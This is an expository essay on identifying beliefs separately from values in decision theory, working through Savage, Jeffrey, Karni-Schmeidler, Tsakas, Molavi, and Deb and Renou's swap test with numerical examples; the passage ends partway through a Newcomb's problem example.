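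This is why critics regard the assumption as a convention. Tsakas calls it an arbitrary choice among models that fit equally well. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls it "a metaphysical commitment of sorts", because no bet could count against it where the axioms hold. Baccelli accepts simplicity as a good reason to keep a useful approximation that doesn't quite fit the data, but not as a reason to prefer this assumption to alternatives that fit the data just as well.

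Meacham and Weisberg add in *Rejecting Representationalism* that a theorem about how we can represent someone's preferences doesn't show what is in their head. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, even though it is a machine.

Suppose an economist applies Savage's method before and after the person's weights move from 2 and 2 to 3 and 1. The economist will infer that the person's beliefs changed, and would have inferred the same if the person's values had changed instead. Using this result as evidence that values stay fixed would therefore be circular.

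### Mr. Smith's bets

The mathematician Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter, which the economist Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). The letter describes a man whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Baccelli calls him Mr. Smith and considers four ways he might react to her death. In all four, $x has a utility of x for him if she lives.

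| If she dies, he will be | Utility of $x if she dies | What his bets suggest about her death |
|---|---|---|
| cautious with money | √x | nothing consistent |
| ascetic | −x | it is less likely than an impossible event |
| devastated | the same for every x | it has a probability of 0 |
| downhearted | x/2 | it has a probability of 1/3 |

His real probability for her death is 1/3 in the ascetic version and 1/2 in the others, so his bets mislead us every time.

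The cautious Mr. Smith might compare a bet on her death with a bet on an event that has a 10% probability and can occur only if she lives. For a prize of $100, the bet on the unlikely event is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.5. He switches from one bet to the other although his beliefs are the same, which breaks one of Savage's axioms. The ascetic Mr. Smith breaks a different axiom, because he would rather hold a ticket that never pays than one that pays if she dies. In both versions, an observer can at least see that something is wrong.

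The other two versions are more troubling because they satisfy every axiom. The downhearted Mr. Smith gives a weight of 0.5 to each dollar he wins if his wife lives and 0.25 to each dollar he wins if she dies. Under Savage's method, this implies that he thinks the odds are two to one that she will live. If she asked a decision theorist to find out her husband's opinion before deciding on the operation, the answer would be too optimistic, and nothing in his choices would reveal the error.

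Savage replied that the outcomes needed fuller descriptions. If Mr. Smith wins $50 after the operation fails, the outcome is "$50 and the operation has failed", and its utility need not vary with anything. But Savage's theory then requires Mr. Smith to have preferences about acts that can't exist, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" whether or not his wife survives.

Savage's own examples have the same trouble. In one, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that the theory requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. They show that for problems with finitely many acts and outcomes, the theory needs only two acts that have the same outcome in every state. This removes most of the impossible acts, but the probabilities still depend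 on assuming that each of those two outcomes is equally valuable in every state, which we can't do with Mr. Smith's money.

According to Tsakas, Savage admitted that the problem was serious and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### What ordinary bets can show

Bets do reveal some facts about values. When we change the probabilities and adjust the utilities to keep choices the same, we multiply every utility in a given state by the same positive number. We can also add a constant in each state without affecting choices. Neither change can reverse the ranking of two prizes within a state or alter the relative sizes of the gaps between prizes.

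Suppose the woman with the paralysed husband is choosing between options that pay only if he recovers. She is indifferent between $50 and a 50% chance of $100. A month later, she would need a 70% chance of $100 to give up the $50. A change in how likely she thinks he is to recover could not explain this, because both options pay only if he does. Her utilities for different amounts of money if he recovers have changed relative to each other.

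This is a real test only if the states are described finely enough. For example, she may have learned that a $50 treatment is about to go on sale. "He recovers" would then cover several different situations, and the change could still be one of belief.

Ordinary bets can't show how the value of something in one state compares with its value in another, and many of the changes we care about are changes in this comparison. If a man who used to bet equally on his wife's survival and death starts to prefer bets on her survival, he may have heard good news from the surgeon or come to love her more.

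Some theorists accept this and give up on separating the two. They record only the weights, which Baccelli says are enough to predict much of the behaviour that interests economists. A behaviourist may think there is nothing more to find. Tsakas objects that we sometimes want to use a belief outside the setting in which we measured it, for example to predict whether the wife will book a holiday for next summer. But the value of a holiday to her also depends on whether her husband is well, so we would need to know those values too.

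### Jeffrey's theory

Jeffrey's theory, which gives the agent a probability P and a desirability V for each proposition, avoids the impossible acts. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the ways it could be true. If A and B can't both be true, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The theory pays for its economy by losing the unique probability. As Meacham and Weisberg note, Savage's theorem delivers one and Jeffrey's does not. Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker found that the following replacements preserve all of an agent's preferences:

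P' = P(cV + d)

V' = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

The constants a, b, c and d have to meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than 0, so that a higher V always means a higher V';
- cV + d is greater than 0 for every proposition with a positive probability, so that no probability becomes zero or negative;
- cV + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the new probabilities still add up to 1.

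P' equals cPV + dP, and P'V' equals aPV + bP. When A and B can't both be true, the values of P and PV for "A or B" are the sums of their values for A and B. The same is therefore true of P' and P'V', so the replacements still satisfy the averaging formula.

Say that an agent gives A a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, while not-A has a desirability of −1. A certain truth then has a desirability of 0. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, we get:

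| | A | not-A |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V | 1 | −1 |
| P' | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| V' | 0.67 | −2 |

Both versions rank A above a proposition that is certain to be true, and rank that proposition above not-A. An observer who used the first version on Monday and the second on Tuesday would report that the agent had become much more confident of A and now disliked not-A twice as much, even though the agent hadn't changed.

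An online forum post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, reports a related observation by Vladimir Nesov, that we can represent the same preferences with two probability functions instead of a probability and a utility. In the example, adding 2 to each desirability gives 3 for A and 1 for not-A. Weighted by probability, A then supplies 1.5 of the total of 2, or 75%. This share equals P'(A), so the same number appears as a belief in one version and as a share of the value in the other.

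How far the probabilities can move depends on how good and how bad the agent thinks things could get. In the example, d must be 1 and cV + 1 must be positive. If 1 and −1 are the most extreme desirabilities, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and P'(A) can be anything between 0 and 1. If some propositions have desirabilities of 10 and −10, c must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and P'(A) between 0.45 and 0.55. If desirability has no limit in either direction, c must be 0, and the probability of A is exactly 0.5. A limit in even one direction allows other values of c.

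So Jeffrey's theory can identify beliefs, but only for agents who can conceive of a prospect better than any given good and a prospect worse than any given evil. It would be odd if a person needed this ability to have definite beliefs about tomorrow's weather. Savage's axioms require the opposite, that utility be bounded.

### Gambles over the states themselves

We can get further by asking about gambles that include the state in the prize. The economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed this in the early 1980s. Imagine asking the downhearted Mr. Smith to choose between two lotteries:

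- a 50% chance that his wife lives and he gets $50, and a 50% chance that she dies and he gets nothing;
- a 50% chance that she lives and he gets nothing, and a 50% chance that she dies and he gets $100.

Both lotteries state the same chances of his wife surviving, so his own opinion of the operation doesn't affect his choice. If he is indifferent between them, he values a dollar half as much in the state where she dies. We can now correct his real bets, which gave each dollar a weight of 0.5 if she lives and 0.25 if she dies. Dividing these weights by the utilities of 1 and 0.5 gives a probability of 0.5 for each state, which is what he believes.

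But nobody can offer Mr. Smith these lotteries, so he has to imagine having different beliefs and say what he would choose. In Karni and Schmeidler's full theory, he also has to compare lotteries in which his wife's chances differ. Baccelli remarks that no such choice exists for an agent who always acts on one set of beliefs. The theory assumes that his answers about imaginary lotteries agree with his real preferences within each state. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

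In the umbrella example, a gamble with known odds seemed to separate a change in the forecast from a change in values. But we would have to control the weather to offer that gamble with real rain. We could use a garden hose instead, if being soaked by a hose is as bad as being soaked by rain, but there is no such substitute in the example of Mr. Smith's wife.

*On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) examines which systems of this type give a unique answer. The 1983 system of Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind does not, because it requires the theorist to pick an auxiliary probability arbitrarily. The system based on lotteries like Mr. Smith's gives a unique answer, but its probabilities can differ from the standard ones even when preferences look state-independent, as in the case of the downhearted Mr. Smith.

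### Influencing events and learning from them

Drèze approached the problem through people's power to influence events. In his example, an archer who is offered $100 for missing a target may miss on purpose, so we learn little from the bet about how good he thinks his aim is. Economists call this moral hazard and usually treat it as a nuisance, but what people try to bring about is also evidence of what they value.

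Suppose that with no money at stake the archer doesn't care whether he hits the target. We offer him $50 for a hit, and find that he becomes indifferent again only when we also offer $100 for a miss. Then $50 after a hit is worth as much to him as $100 after a miss. We can learn this from which result he would try for, without knowing how likely he thinks a hit is. We can then correct his bets for the difference between what money is worth to him after a hit and after a miss.

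The method assumes that hitting the target takes no more effort than missing it, which is doubtful in archery. It also works only for people who can influence the event, and as Tsakas points out, it can't measure beliefs about past events. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019), Baccelli argues that the literature is wrong to regard such influence as the only route to a solution. We may also fail to notice the influence. Baccelli says in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (2019) that moral hazard need not observably conflict with Savage's framework.

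*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that we can also recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option after receiving signals. This requires data from two situations, one strictly more informative than the other, or from a single situation if we know how the signals work.

As a rough illustration of how this is possible, suppose a loan officer reads a credit report on every applicant. The report is favourable for 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't. The officer lends whenever it is favourable, which is 55% of the time. If p is the officer's prior probability that an applicant would repay, then 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.55, so p is 0.5. By Bayes's theorem, an applicant has a 73% chance of repaying after a favourable report and a 22% chance after an unfavourable one. Since the officer lends at 73% and refuses at 22%, a bad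 loan must be, for the officer, between about 0.3 and 2.7 times as bad as a good loan is good. Reports with more grades would narrow the range.

Lu suggests using the method to look for bias in lending, hiring and medical advice, where it matters whether a decision-maker turns people down because of expectations or feelings about them. This is close to what we want to know about changes in behaviour. But the method works only if the officer's prior matches how often the signals really arrive and the officer revises it by conditioning. It also needs many separate decisions, so we can't use it for Mr. Smith's wife, who has one operation. A further problem for our purposes is that the officer's values have to stay the same while we collect the data. We could compare one year's values with the next year's only by assuming that they didn't change within either year.

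### Asking people what they believe

Asking the agent would be much quicker. In the example from Jeffrey's theory, if the agent tells us that A and not-A are equally likely, c must be 0 and only one probability function is left. This works only if the agent is honest and knows what they believe.

Economists often try to encourage honesty by paying for accurate forecasts. A common method, the quadratic scoring rule, deducts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas shows that this brings the original problem back, because the payment turns the forecast into another bet. Suppose the woman with the paralysed husband gives him a 50% chance of recovery, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her if he recovers. Losing money to the penalty would then matter more to her if he recovers, so her best report is 67%.

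Tsakas's solution is to ask her about something else. Her husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo, and she doesn't learn which he got. We ask how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he doesn't. Each answer earns money only in the state it refers to, so the difference in what money is worth between the two states can't distort it. Say that her answers are 80% and 40%. If r is her probability of recovery, the two must average out to the known 50%:

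0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

This makes r equal to 0.25. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, and since half of all patients get the placebo, her probability of recovery without the drug is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

An observer could do this before and after her betting changed. If she gave the same probability both times, the change in her betting would have to come from a change in how much money was worth to her in each state. This is about as close as the static theory gets to a direct test for a change of values.

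The test has its own assumptions. Once the wife knows whether her husband has recovered, she must not care whether he took the drug. She must also accept the 50% figure and think that the placebo does nothing. Tsakas acknowledges that the wife's ordinary choices couldn't confirm any of these assumptions. The advantage is that we can choose a question that makes them plausible. If she believes in placebo effects, we can ask about a gene that is linked to recovery and that half of all men carry. We can far more easily believe that she doesn't care which gene her husband has than that she doesn't care whether he can walk.

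### When people care about their own beliefs

All these methods assume that beliefs affect choices only through what people expect to happen. Some people also care about the beliefs themselves. An investor may avoid opening a banking app when the market is down because bad news is painful, and may become overconfident after good news. Such a person's values depend on their beliefs, which makes the two even harder to separate.

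Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, uses choices between what he calls contingent menus, which determine the options a person will have later, depending on the state of the world. For example, when the investor opens the app, what they see gives them news about the market and also determines how much they can withdraw. By choosing among such menus, people show what they would like to know and which options they would like to have once they know it.

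Salonia explains that choices between sources of information can't reveal which beliefs a person who revises beliefs by conditioning would like to have, because the new probabilities must average out to the old one. For example, a report that is equally likely to move the investor's probability from 0.5 up to 0.9 or down to 0.1 leaves the average at 0.5.

People who distort new information reveal this when they want to commit to their choices before receiving it. In one of Salonia's examples, a donor is deciding how much money to give to a stranger, who will receive only part of it. The donor can find out how large that part is. If she wants to know, but also wants to commit in advance to a gift for each possible answer, she apparently expects to distort the answer once she has it. Salonia's axioms link this temptation to the beliefs she would prefer to hold. When her choices satisfy the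 axioms, we can work out her prior beliefs, her tastes for outcomes and for beliefs, and how far she departs from Bayes's theorem.

The donor has to foresee her own distortions, or she would see no need to commit. Salonia cites evidence that most people whose plans are inconsistent over time have at least some such foresight. A more awkward limitation is that the method could not identify the donor's tastes for beliefs if she cared just as much about her beliefs but always revised them correctly.

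## Can learning alone explain any sequence of choices?

A pure learner is an agent with fixed values whose beliefs change only by conditioning. Such an agent could give up coffee in January, go back to it in March and give it up again in June, even though its values may seem to keep shifting. Suppose the agent abstains whenever its probability that coffee is harmful exceeds 0.5, and it reads three studies. The January study raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the March study lowers it to 0.2, and the June study raises it to 0.8 again.

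We can always describe evidence that would have these effects. Bayes's theorem is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Raising the probability that coffee is harmful from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the odds from 1 to 4, so the January result must have been four times as likely if coffee is harmful as if it isn't. The March result lowered the odds from 4 to 1/4, so it must have been sixteen times as likely if coffee is harmless as if it is harmful. Evidence of the right strength can take an agent from any probability between 0 and 1 to any other.

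An observer who doesn't know what the coffee drinker read therefore can't rule out fixed values. Economists call choices rationalizable if some beliefs, information and utilities that a model allows would produce them. Whether learning alone can rationalize every sequence of choices depends on what the observer may assume about the agent's information and values.

### When the observer knows nothing about the information

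Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered laboratory subjects who receive signals and report which state of the world they think most likely. They showed that any sequence of reports is consistent with correct updating unless we restrict what the subjects may believe about the experiment. This includes reports that look like overconfidence or a stubborn refusal to change one's mind.

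Suppose an urn contains either mostly red balls or mostly blue ones. A subject sees four red balls and reports that the urn is mostly blue. This report is reasonable if the subject suspects the experimenter of picking out misleading balls, because red balls are then evidence for blue. Shmaya and Yariv conclude that laboratory data can test a theory of updating only together with an assumption about how subjects understand the experiment.

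An experimenter can limit these suspicions, perhaps by drawing the balls in front of the subject. If the only possible signals are "red" and "blue", a pure learner's prior probability must lie between her two posteriors. A subject who starts at 0.5 and would move to 0.7 after a red ball and 0.6 after a blue one can't be a pure learner, because she could have foreseen that she would become more confident whichever ball came out.

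Outside the laboratory, we rarely know which signals people could have received. In *Tests of Bayesian Rationality*, Molavi (2021) considers an observer who can't see the signals but can work out people's exact probabilities from their actions. The observer can also see how beliefs change in a large population of people who start out alike and receive independent signals. Not seeing the signals turns out to matter more than these advantages.

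According to Molavi, the observer can test only whether people's posteriors are absolutely continuous with respect to their priors. This means that if an agent gave something a probability of zero before, it must still have a probability of zero afterwards. Bayes's theorem requires this because it multiplies the old probability by another number, so zero stays zero. Learning alone could explain why someone's probability that coffee is harmful rose from one in a billion to near certainty, but it can't explain any rise from zero.

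There are two technical qualifications. When there are infinitely many possibilities, Molavi also requires a limit on how many times larger a probability can become. If people receive a signal they had thought impossible, Bayes's theorem doesn't apply, so they could end up believing anything.

Molavi's own example shows how little the condition excludes. Everyone gives a claim a probability of 0.5. Later, a quarter of them give it 0.8 and the rest are certain of it, so everyone has become more confident. This seems to be the same problem as with the urn, but suppose that they had all expected one of three signals, with these probabilities:

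| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Claim is false | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.4375 |

After signal A, the probability of the claim is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8. After signal B, it is 1. Signal C would have proved the claim false, and everyone gave it almost a 44% chance of arriving, but it never arrives. A quarter of the people receive A and three quarters receive B. They all update correctly, although they were badly wrong about what evidence to expect.

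Molavi's numbers could be consistent with Bayes's theorem only if there were a mistake of this kind. Observers can use stricter tests if they can assume that people know how their evidence arises, or if they can ask people how probable they consider every signal as well as the claim. Watching people for longer doesn't help, nor does seeing some of their signals if they may have received others in private.

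Molavi asked whether people follow Bayes's theorem, and he took their values as known. His result makes it easier to defend the claim that a person's values never change. If each choice in a series of separate choices would be best under some probabilities that rule nothing out, then some course of learning would produce those probabilities in that order. But this makes the claim no more likely to be true, since we could explain the choices this way whether or not the person's values had changed.

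### When the observer knows the utilities

A test is more promising when earlier choices affect the results of later ones. In *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) assume the observer knows the agent's utility for every complete sequence of actions in every state, but doesn't know the agent's prior or what the agent learns along the way.

In one of their examples, a chief executive can invest in a project in two rounds. Each round costs 1, and the project returns 4 if conditions are good and the company has paid for both rounds.

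| | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Learning could explain why the executive invests and then pulls back, which critics may call incompetent because not investing would have been better in either state. Perhaps the executive first heard news that raised the probability of good conditions to 0.9, which made investing twice worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Worse news then lowered the probability to 0.1. Continuing was now worth −1.6, so it was better to stop and lose 1.

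In their other main example, a firm must bet on technology X or technology Y. It gets 5 for the better technology and 3 for the other. It can also wait a year, but then it gets only a fraction δ of these amounts. If δ is 0.7, a firm that waits can get at most 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. If it tosses a coin and bets immediately, its expected payoff is 4, whichever technology is better. A firm with these utilities would therefore never wait, whatever it expected to learn.

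Waiting makes sense only if 5δ is at least 4, so δ must be at least 0.8. If δ is 0.9, for example, the firm may think the technologies equally promising and expect to find out which is better within the year. Waiting is then worth 4.5.

The coin toss is an example of what de Oliveira and Lamba call a deviation rule, which replaces the actions an agent was going to take with other actions. At each point, the rule may depend only on what the agent has planned and done so far. They prove that learning cannot explain a sequence of actions exactly when some deviation rule meets two conditions:

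- it does better than the observed sequence in every state;
- it does no worse than any other sequence in any state.

Such a rule shows that learning alone cannot explain the sequence. Whatever the agent knew, following the rule would have left it better off in the case we observed and no worse off if events had gone differently, so an agent who maximises expected utility would have followed it. De Oliveira and Lamba show conversely that whenever learning alone cannot explain a sequence, a single rule is enough to prove it. This is more surprising, because we might have expected to need a different rule for each kind of information the agent could have had. They also show that a computer can look for the rule with linear programming, a standard method.

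No such rule exists for the executive. "Don't invest if you are going to pull back" isn't allowed, because the executive doesn't yet know that bad news is coming when making the first investment. "Never invest" is allowed, but it would give up a profit of 2 if conditions were good and the executive invested twice.

Learning can explain even more if the agent is risk-averse. Suppose that the 5 and 3 are amounts of money and that the firm's utility is the square root of what it receives. The coin toss is then worth the same to the firm as a guaranteed 3.94, and learning could explain waiting for any δ above about 0.79. De Oliveira and Lamba prove in general that the more risk-averse an agent is, the more sequences are rationalizable. An observer who underestimates the agent's risk aversion could therefore reject a correct explanation.

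They also assume that what the agent learns doesn't depend on what the agent does. This is often false, since many people take a badly paid internship to find out whether they like the work. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) extends the result to agents whose information can depend on their past actions.

If we don't know the firm's δ, we can use its choices to estimate it. A firm that waits must have a δ of at least 0.8. If it bets immediately the next time it faces such a choice, we can't conclude that it has become less patient, because it may have expected to learn nothing by waiting. But if it instead takes 3.5 now over a guaranteed 5 in a year, its δ is now at most 0.7, and no news about the two technologies could explain both this choice and its earlier decision to wait. Higher interest rates might explain both, but they would be a change in the firm's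 circumstances rather than its values. To find evidence of changed values this way, we need two choices that no single utility function could explain.

### When two people share their information

We seldom know anyone's utilities in advance. In *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, Deb and Renou (2021) allow utilities to be unknown, as long as they stay fixed and at least two people share all their information.

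Suppose Ann and Ben see the same weather forecast every morning. Both assign a utility of 10 to a walk without an umbrella if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. A walk with an umbrella has a utility of 6 for Ann and 4 for Ben, whether or not it rains. If the probability of rain is p, going without one has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p), so Ann takes an umbrella when p is above 0.4 and Ben when p is above 0.6.

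| Probability of rain | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | no umbrella | no umbrella |
| Between 0.4 and 0.6 | umbrella | no umbrella |
| Above 0.6 | umbrella | umbrella |

Ann takes an umbrella at every probability of rain at which Ben does. So if only Ann takes one on Monday and only Ben takes one on Tuesday, a change in the forecast can't explain the switch.

The same is true for any other pair of thresholds. Call Ann's threshold a and Ben's b. On Monday the probability of rain must have been above a and below b, so a is less than b. On Tuesday it must have been above b and below a, so b is less than a. These can't both be true if the thresholds stayed the same. (We have to assume that neither of them is exactly indifferent, because an indifferent person could do either.)

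The observer doesn't need to know the forecast or either threshold, and the two days can be months apart. Ann and Ben can form their beliefs using Bayes's theorem or any other method, as long as they arrive at the same probability. Molavi took values as known and asked what we could learn about updating. This test can provide evidence against fixed values, but it reveals nothing about updating.

Deb and Renou prove that the swap is the only pattern their model rules out. If no two people ever swap, we can order everyone so that whenever a person takes an umbrella, everyone earlier in the order does too. We then give people thresholds that rise along the order. For each day, we choose a probability of rain above the thresholds of those who took umbrellas and below the thresholds of those who didn't. As with the coffee drinker, some evidence would produce each of these probabilities.

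The test becomes more demanding as more people share the information. Once past choices have revealed the order of three people's thresholds, only four of the eight combinations of choices can occur the next day. With ten people, only 11 of the 1,024 combinations could occur. But the model always allows everyone to make the same choice, so a unanimous change of behaviour can't count against fixed values.

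It can also miss a real change in one person. Suppose Ben comes to hate getting wet and his threshold drops from 0.6 to 0.3. If the probability of rain is 0.5 on Monday and 0.35 on Tuesday, only Ann takes an umbrella on Monday and only Ben takes one on Tuesday, so we see a swap. If the probability is 0.5 on both days, they both take umbrellas on Tuesday and we see nothing unusual. If Ben's threshold had dropped only to 0.45, it would still be above Ann's, and no forecast would reveal the change.

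### Two employers

Deb and Renou suggest using the test to detect discrimination. In their example, two employers receive the same six job applications, three from men and three from women, and decide whom to interview.

| Applicant | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | invites | invites |
| Man 2 | invites | rejects |
| Man 3 | rejects | rejects |
| Woman 1 | rejects | rejects |
| Woman 2 | rejects | invites |
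| Woman 3 | invites | invites |

The employers want to interview only productive applicants, but they may disagree about how bad it is to interview an unproductive one or miss a productive one. If they have the same beliefs and each uses a single threshold, the choices in the table are impossible, because one employer interviews Man 2 but not Woman 2 and the other does the reverse.

There is no swap among the men or among the women. Employer 1 invites every man whom Employer 2 invites and one more, so Employer 1 must have the lower threshold for men. By the same reasoning, Employer 2 has the lower threshold for women. For example, both employers might give the men probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of being productive, and the women 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. These probabilities fit the table if Employer 1 has a threshold of 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women, and Employer 2 has the reverse. Deb and Renou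 treat this pattern of invitations as suggestive evidence that at least one employer has a taste for hiring one sex over the other. A swap among the women alone would instead suggest that the employers had different beliefs about women.

To look for changes in values, we could divide the choices by date instead of by sex. If there is no swap before the end of June and none afterwards, but the order of the thresholds reverses between the two periods, then a single change of values around that time would explain the data. We would have to choose the date for an independent reason, such as a change of management. Otherwise we could cut any set of choices into pieces too short to contain a swap, and explain anything by saying that values changed between the pieces.

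### Why private information removes the test

Suppose that on Tuesday the forecast gives rain a 30% chance, but Ben also hears a radio warning that raises his probability to 0.7. Ben takes an umbrella and Ann doesn't, though their thresholds are still 0.6 and 0.4. If there is no limit on what private signals people can receive, we can choose each person's beliefs separately, as we did with the coffee drinker. Every pattern of choices is then rationalizable, even if everyone has the same utilities.

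Deb and Renou also consider a case between these extremes, in which people agree on whether news is good or bad but disagree about how strong it is. Imagine that Ann and Ben each own shares in a mine, and keep them in any month when they think it more likely than not that the mine contains gold. Here are their probabilities:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
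| Ben | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Both became more confident in February and less confident in March. Only Ann kept shares in January and only Ben did in March, although both had a threshold of 0.5 throughout. So if two people swap choices between January and March, that is no longer evidence that their values changed. A swap between consecutive months still would be, because one person would have had to become more confident and the other less, even though both read the news the same way.

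This works because whether the mine contains gold never changes. When the facts can change between choices, as the weather does, we lose even this weaker test. Ann and Ben may both wake up thinking that rain has a 20% chance. The same clouds then raise Ann's probability to 30% and Ben's to 70%, and a swap is possible on any pair of days.

Different starting opinions weaken the test less when the facts are fixed. Suppose Ann starts with odds of 1 that the mine contains gold, Ben starts with odds of 1/4, and they agree on how strong each piece of evidence is. Each piece then multiplies both their odds by the same factor. Ann's odds remain four times as high as Ben's, so they still can't swap choices unless a threshold changes.

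### What a swap establishes

If Ann and Ben swap, either their values changed, or they didn't share their beliefs, or some other assumption of the test was false. Even if they see the same forecast, their beliefs may differ, since Ben may trust it less than Ann does. The employers could fail the test because they read the applications in different orders, if what they learn from one application affects how they judge the next. Deb and Renou recommend experiments in which researchers send fictitious applications one round at a time, so that every employer receives them in the same order.

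The test also assumes that the same single uncertain fact matters to both people. Suppose Ann minds rain and Ben minds snow. If rain is forecast for Monday and snow for Tuesday, they will swap with the same beliefs and values as before. Deb and Renou can extend the test to more than two possible states, but only if everyone's choice depends on the same average, such as the expected amount of rain.

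We have also assumed that both of them want an umbrella more when it rains. But Ben might use his as a sunshade and leave it at home in wet weather, which would explain a swap without any change in his values. Deb and Renou show that we can rule this out by watching for longer. Suppose Ben carries his umbrella only when the probability of rain is below b. Then a day when both take umbrellas requires a < b, and a day when neither does requires b < a. So if we see a swap, a day when both take umbrellas and a day when neither does, the thresholds can't be fixed, whichever way Ben uses his umbrella.

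Even a moved threshold doesn't prove that fundamental values have changed. Ben may have lent his raincoat to a friend, or learned that it leaks. Being caught in the rain would then have a worse outcome than before, so he could want an umbrella at a lower probability of rain while caring about staying dry as much as ever.

A third person would help us work out whose choices need explaining. Suppose Cat sees the same forecast and has a threshold of 0.5. On Monday she and Ann take umbrellas and Ben doesn't, and on Tuesday only Ben does. Ann and Cat make the same choice each day, while Ben does the opposite, so the simplest explanation is that something about Ben changed. He may have come to mind the rain more, or he may have listened to the radio.

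## What would an agent that only learns never do?

Comparing Ben's choices with Cat's helped us see that something about Ben had changed. When we can watch only one person, we can compare what she does with what she expected to do. New facts may surprise a pure learner, but she can't expect to want something more tomorrow, on average, than she does today. She also won't abandon a plan that already allowed for the news, or give something up to stay ignorant or to have fewer options. If someone does one of these things, her values may be changing, though there is always another possible explanation.

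### No predictable drift

Suppose Dana is considering a new restaurant for Saturday. Dinner there is worth 10 to her if the chef is good and 0 if not. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the chef is good, so dinner there is worth 6 to her today. A review will appear on Friday, and she thinks it is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. She expects a favourable review to raise her probability to 90% and an unfavourable one to lower it to 30%. Dinner would then be worth 9 or 3, which averages 6, the same as its value today.

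This is true of any evidence. If G means that the chef is good and F that the review is favourable, then

P(F) × P(G given F) + P(not F) × P(G given not F) = P(G and F) + P(G and not F) = P(G)

When Dana conditions on the review, her new probability is one of the two conditional probabilities on the left, so their average must equal her old probability. If her utilities are fixed, the same is true of the expected utility of any option. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. Dana can expect her opinion of the restaurant to change a lot, but she can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

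If she expects the restaurant to be worth 8 to her on average by Friday, she isn't merely learning. Perhaps she expects to care more about good food by then. If a good dinner will be worth 13⅓ instead of 10, the option will be worth 0.6 × 13⅓ = 8. Or perhaps she knows that she gets carried away by reviews and expects to give the chef an 80% chance on average. In that case her values would stay fixed, but her beliefs would change in a way that conditioning doesn't allow. To tell which explanation is right, we have to find out what probabilities she expects to have, so we again face the difficulties of measuring beliefs.

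We also need a scale that means the same thing on both days. We could again offer her a gamble between the new restaurant and an evening at home, and ask how high the chance of the new restaurant must be for her to give up dinner at her usual one. But the comparison works only if her feelings about the usual restaurant and staying at home haven't changed.

The condition is about what Dana expects, so her actual opinion may go from 6 to 9 without violating it. Even a large group may all move in the same direction. In Molavi's example, everyone became more confident because a signal they had all thought fairly likely never arrived. To tell whether a drift violates the condition, an observer therefore has to know what people had expected, or have some reason to think their expectations were accurate.

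### Desire reflection

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that a rational person's probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have for it later. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a matching principle for desires, which he called Desire Reflection:

desirability of X now = expected desirability of X later

A person can foresee some changes in her tastes without violating Desire Reflection. She may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She violates the principle only if she now wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that in the morning she will want an orange for that lunch. If she already wants the orange for tomorrow, a defender of fixed values can say that she has always wanted to eat whatever she would enjoy at the time.

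Arntzenius argues that violating the principle can cost you money. Suppose a stand outside your door gives you orange juice every morning. Today you would pay 10 cents to have coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but you know that tomorrow you will pay 10 cents to have the juice after all. The owner of the stand can take 20 cents from you and serve you the same juice. Arntzenius admits that you could foresee this and refuse to pay the first 10 cents. An observer would then see no odd behaviour, even though your desires were about to reverse.

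For his main argument, Arntzenius needs only the weaker principle that conditioning on evidence should never cause a violation by itself. If a friend started with the same beliefs and utilities as you and has since learned more, you should surely take his advice, even if he can't tell you what he has learned. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as this friend.

An agent can violate even this weaker principle without changing its values, because the violation may result from its decision rule. In Arntzenius's version of Newcomb's problem, Mary can take box A alone or both A and B. Box B contains $1. Box A contains $10 if a predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected her to take only A, and otherwise it is empty. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how well things are likely to go given that one performs it. Taking only A is therefore worth 0.9 × $10 =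 $9, and taking both is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2.

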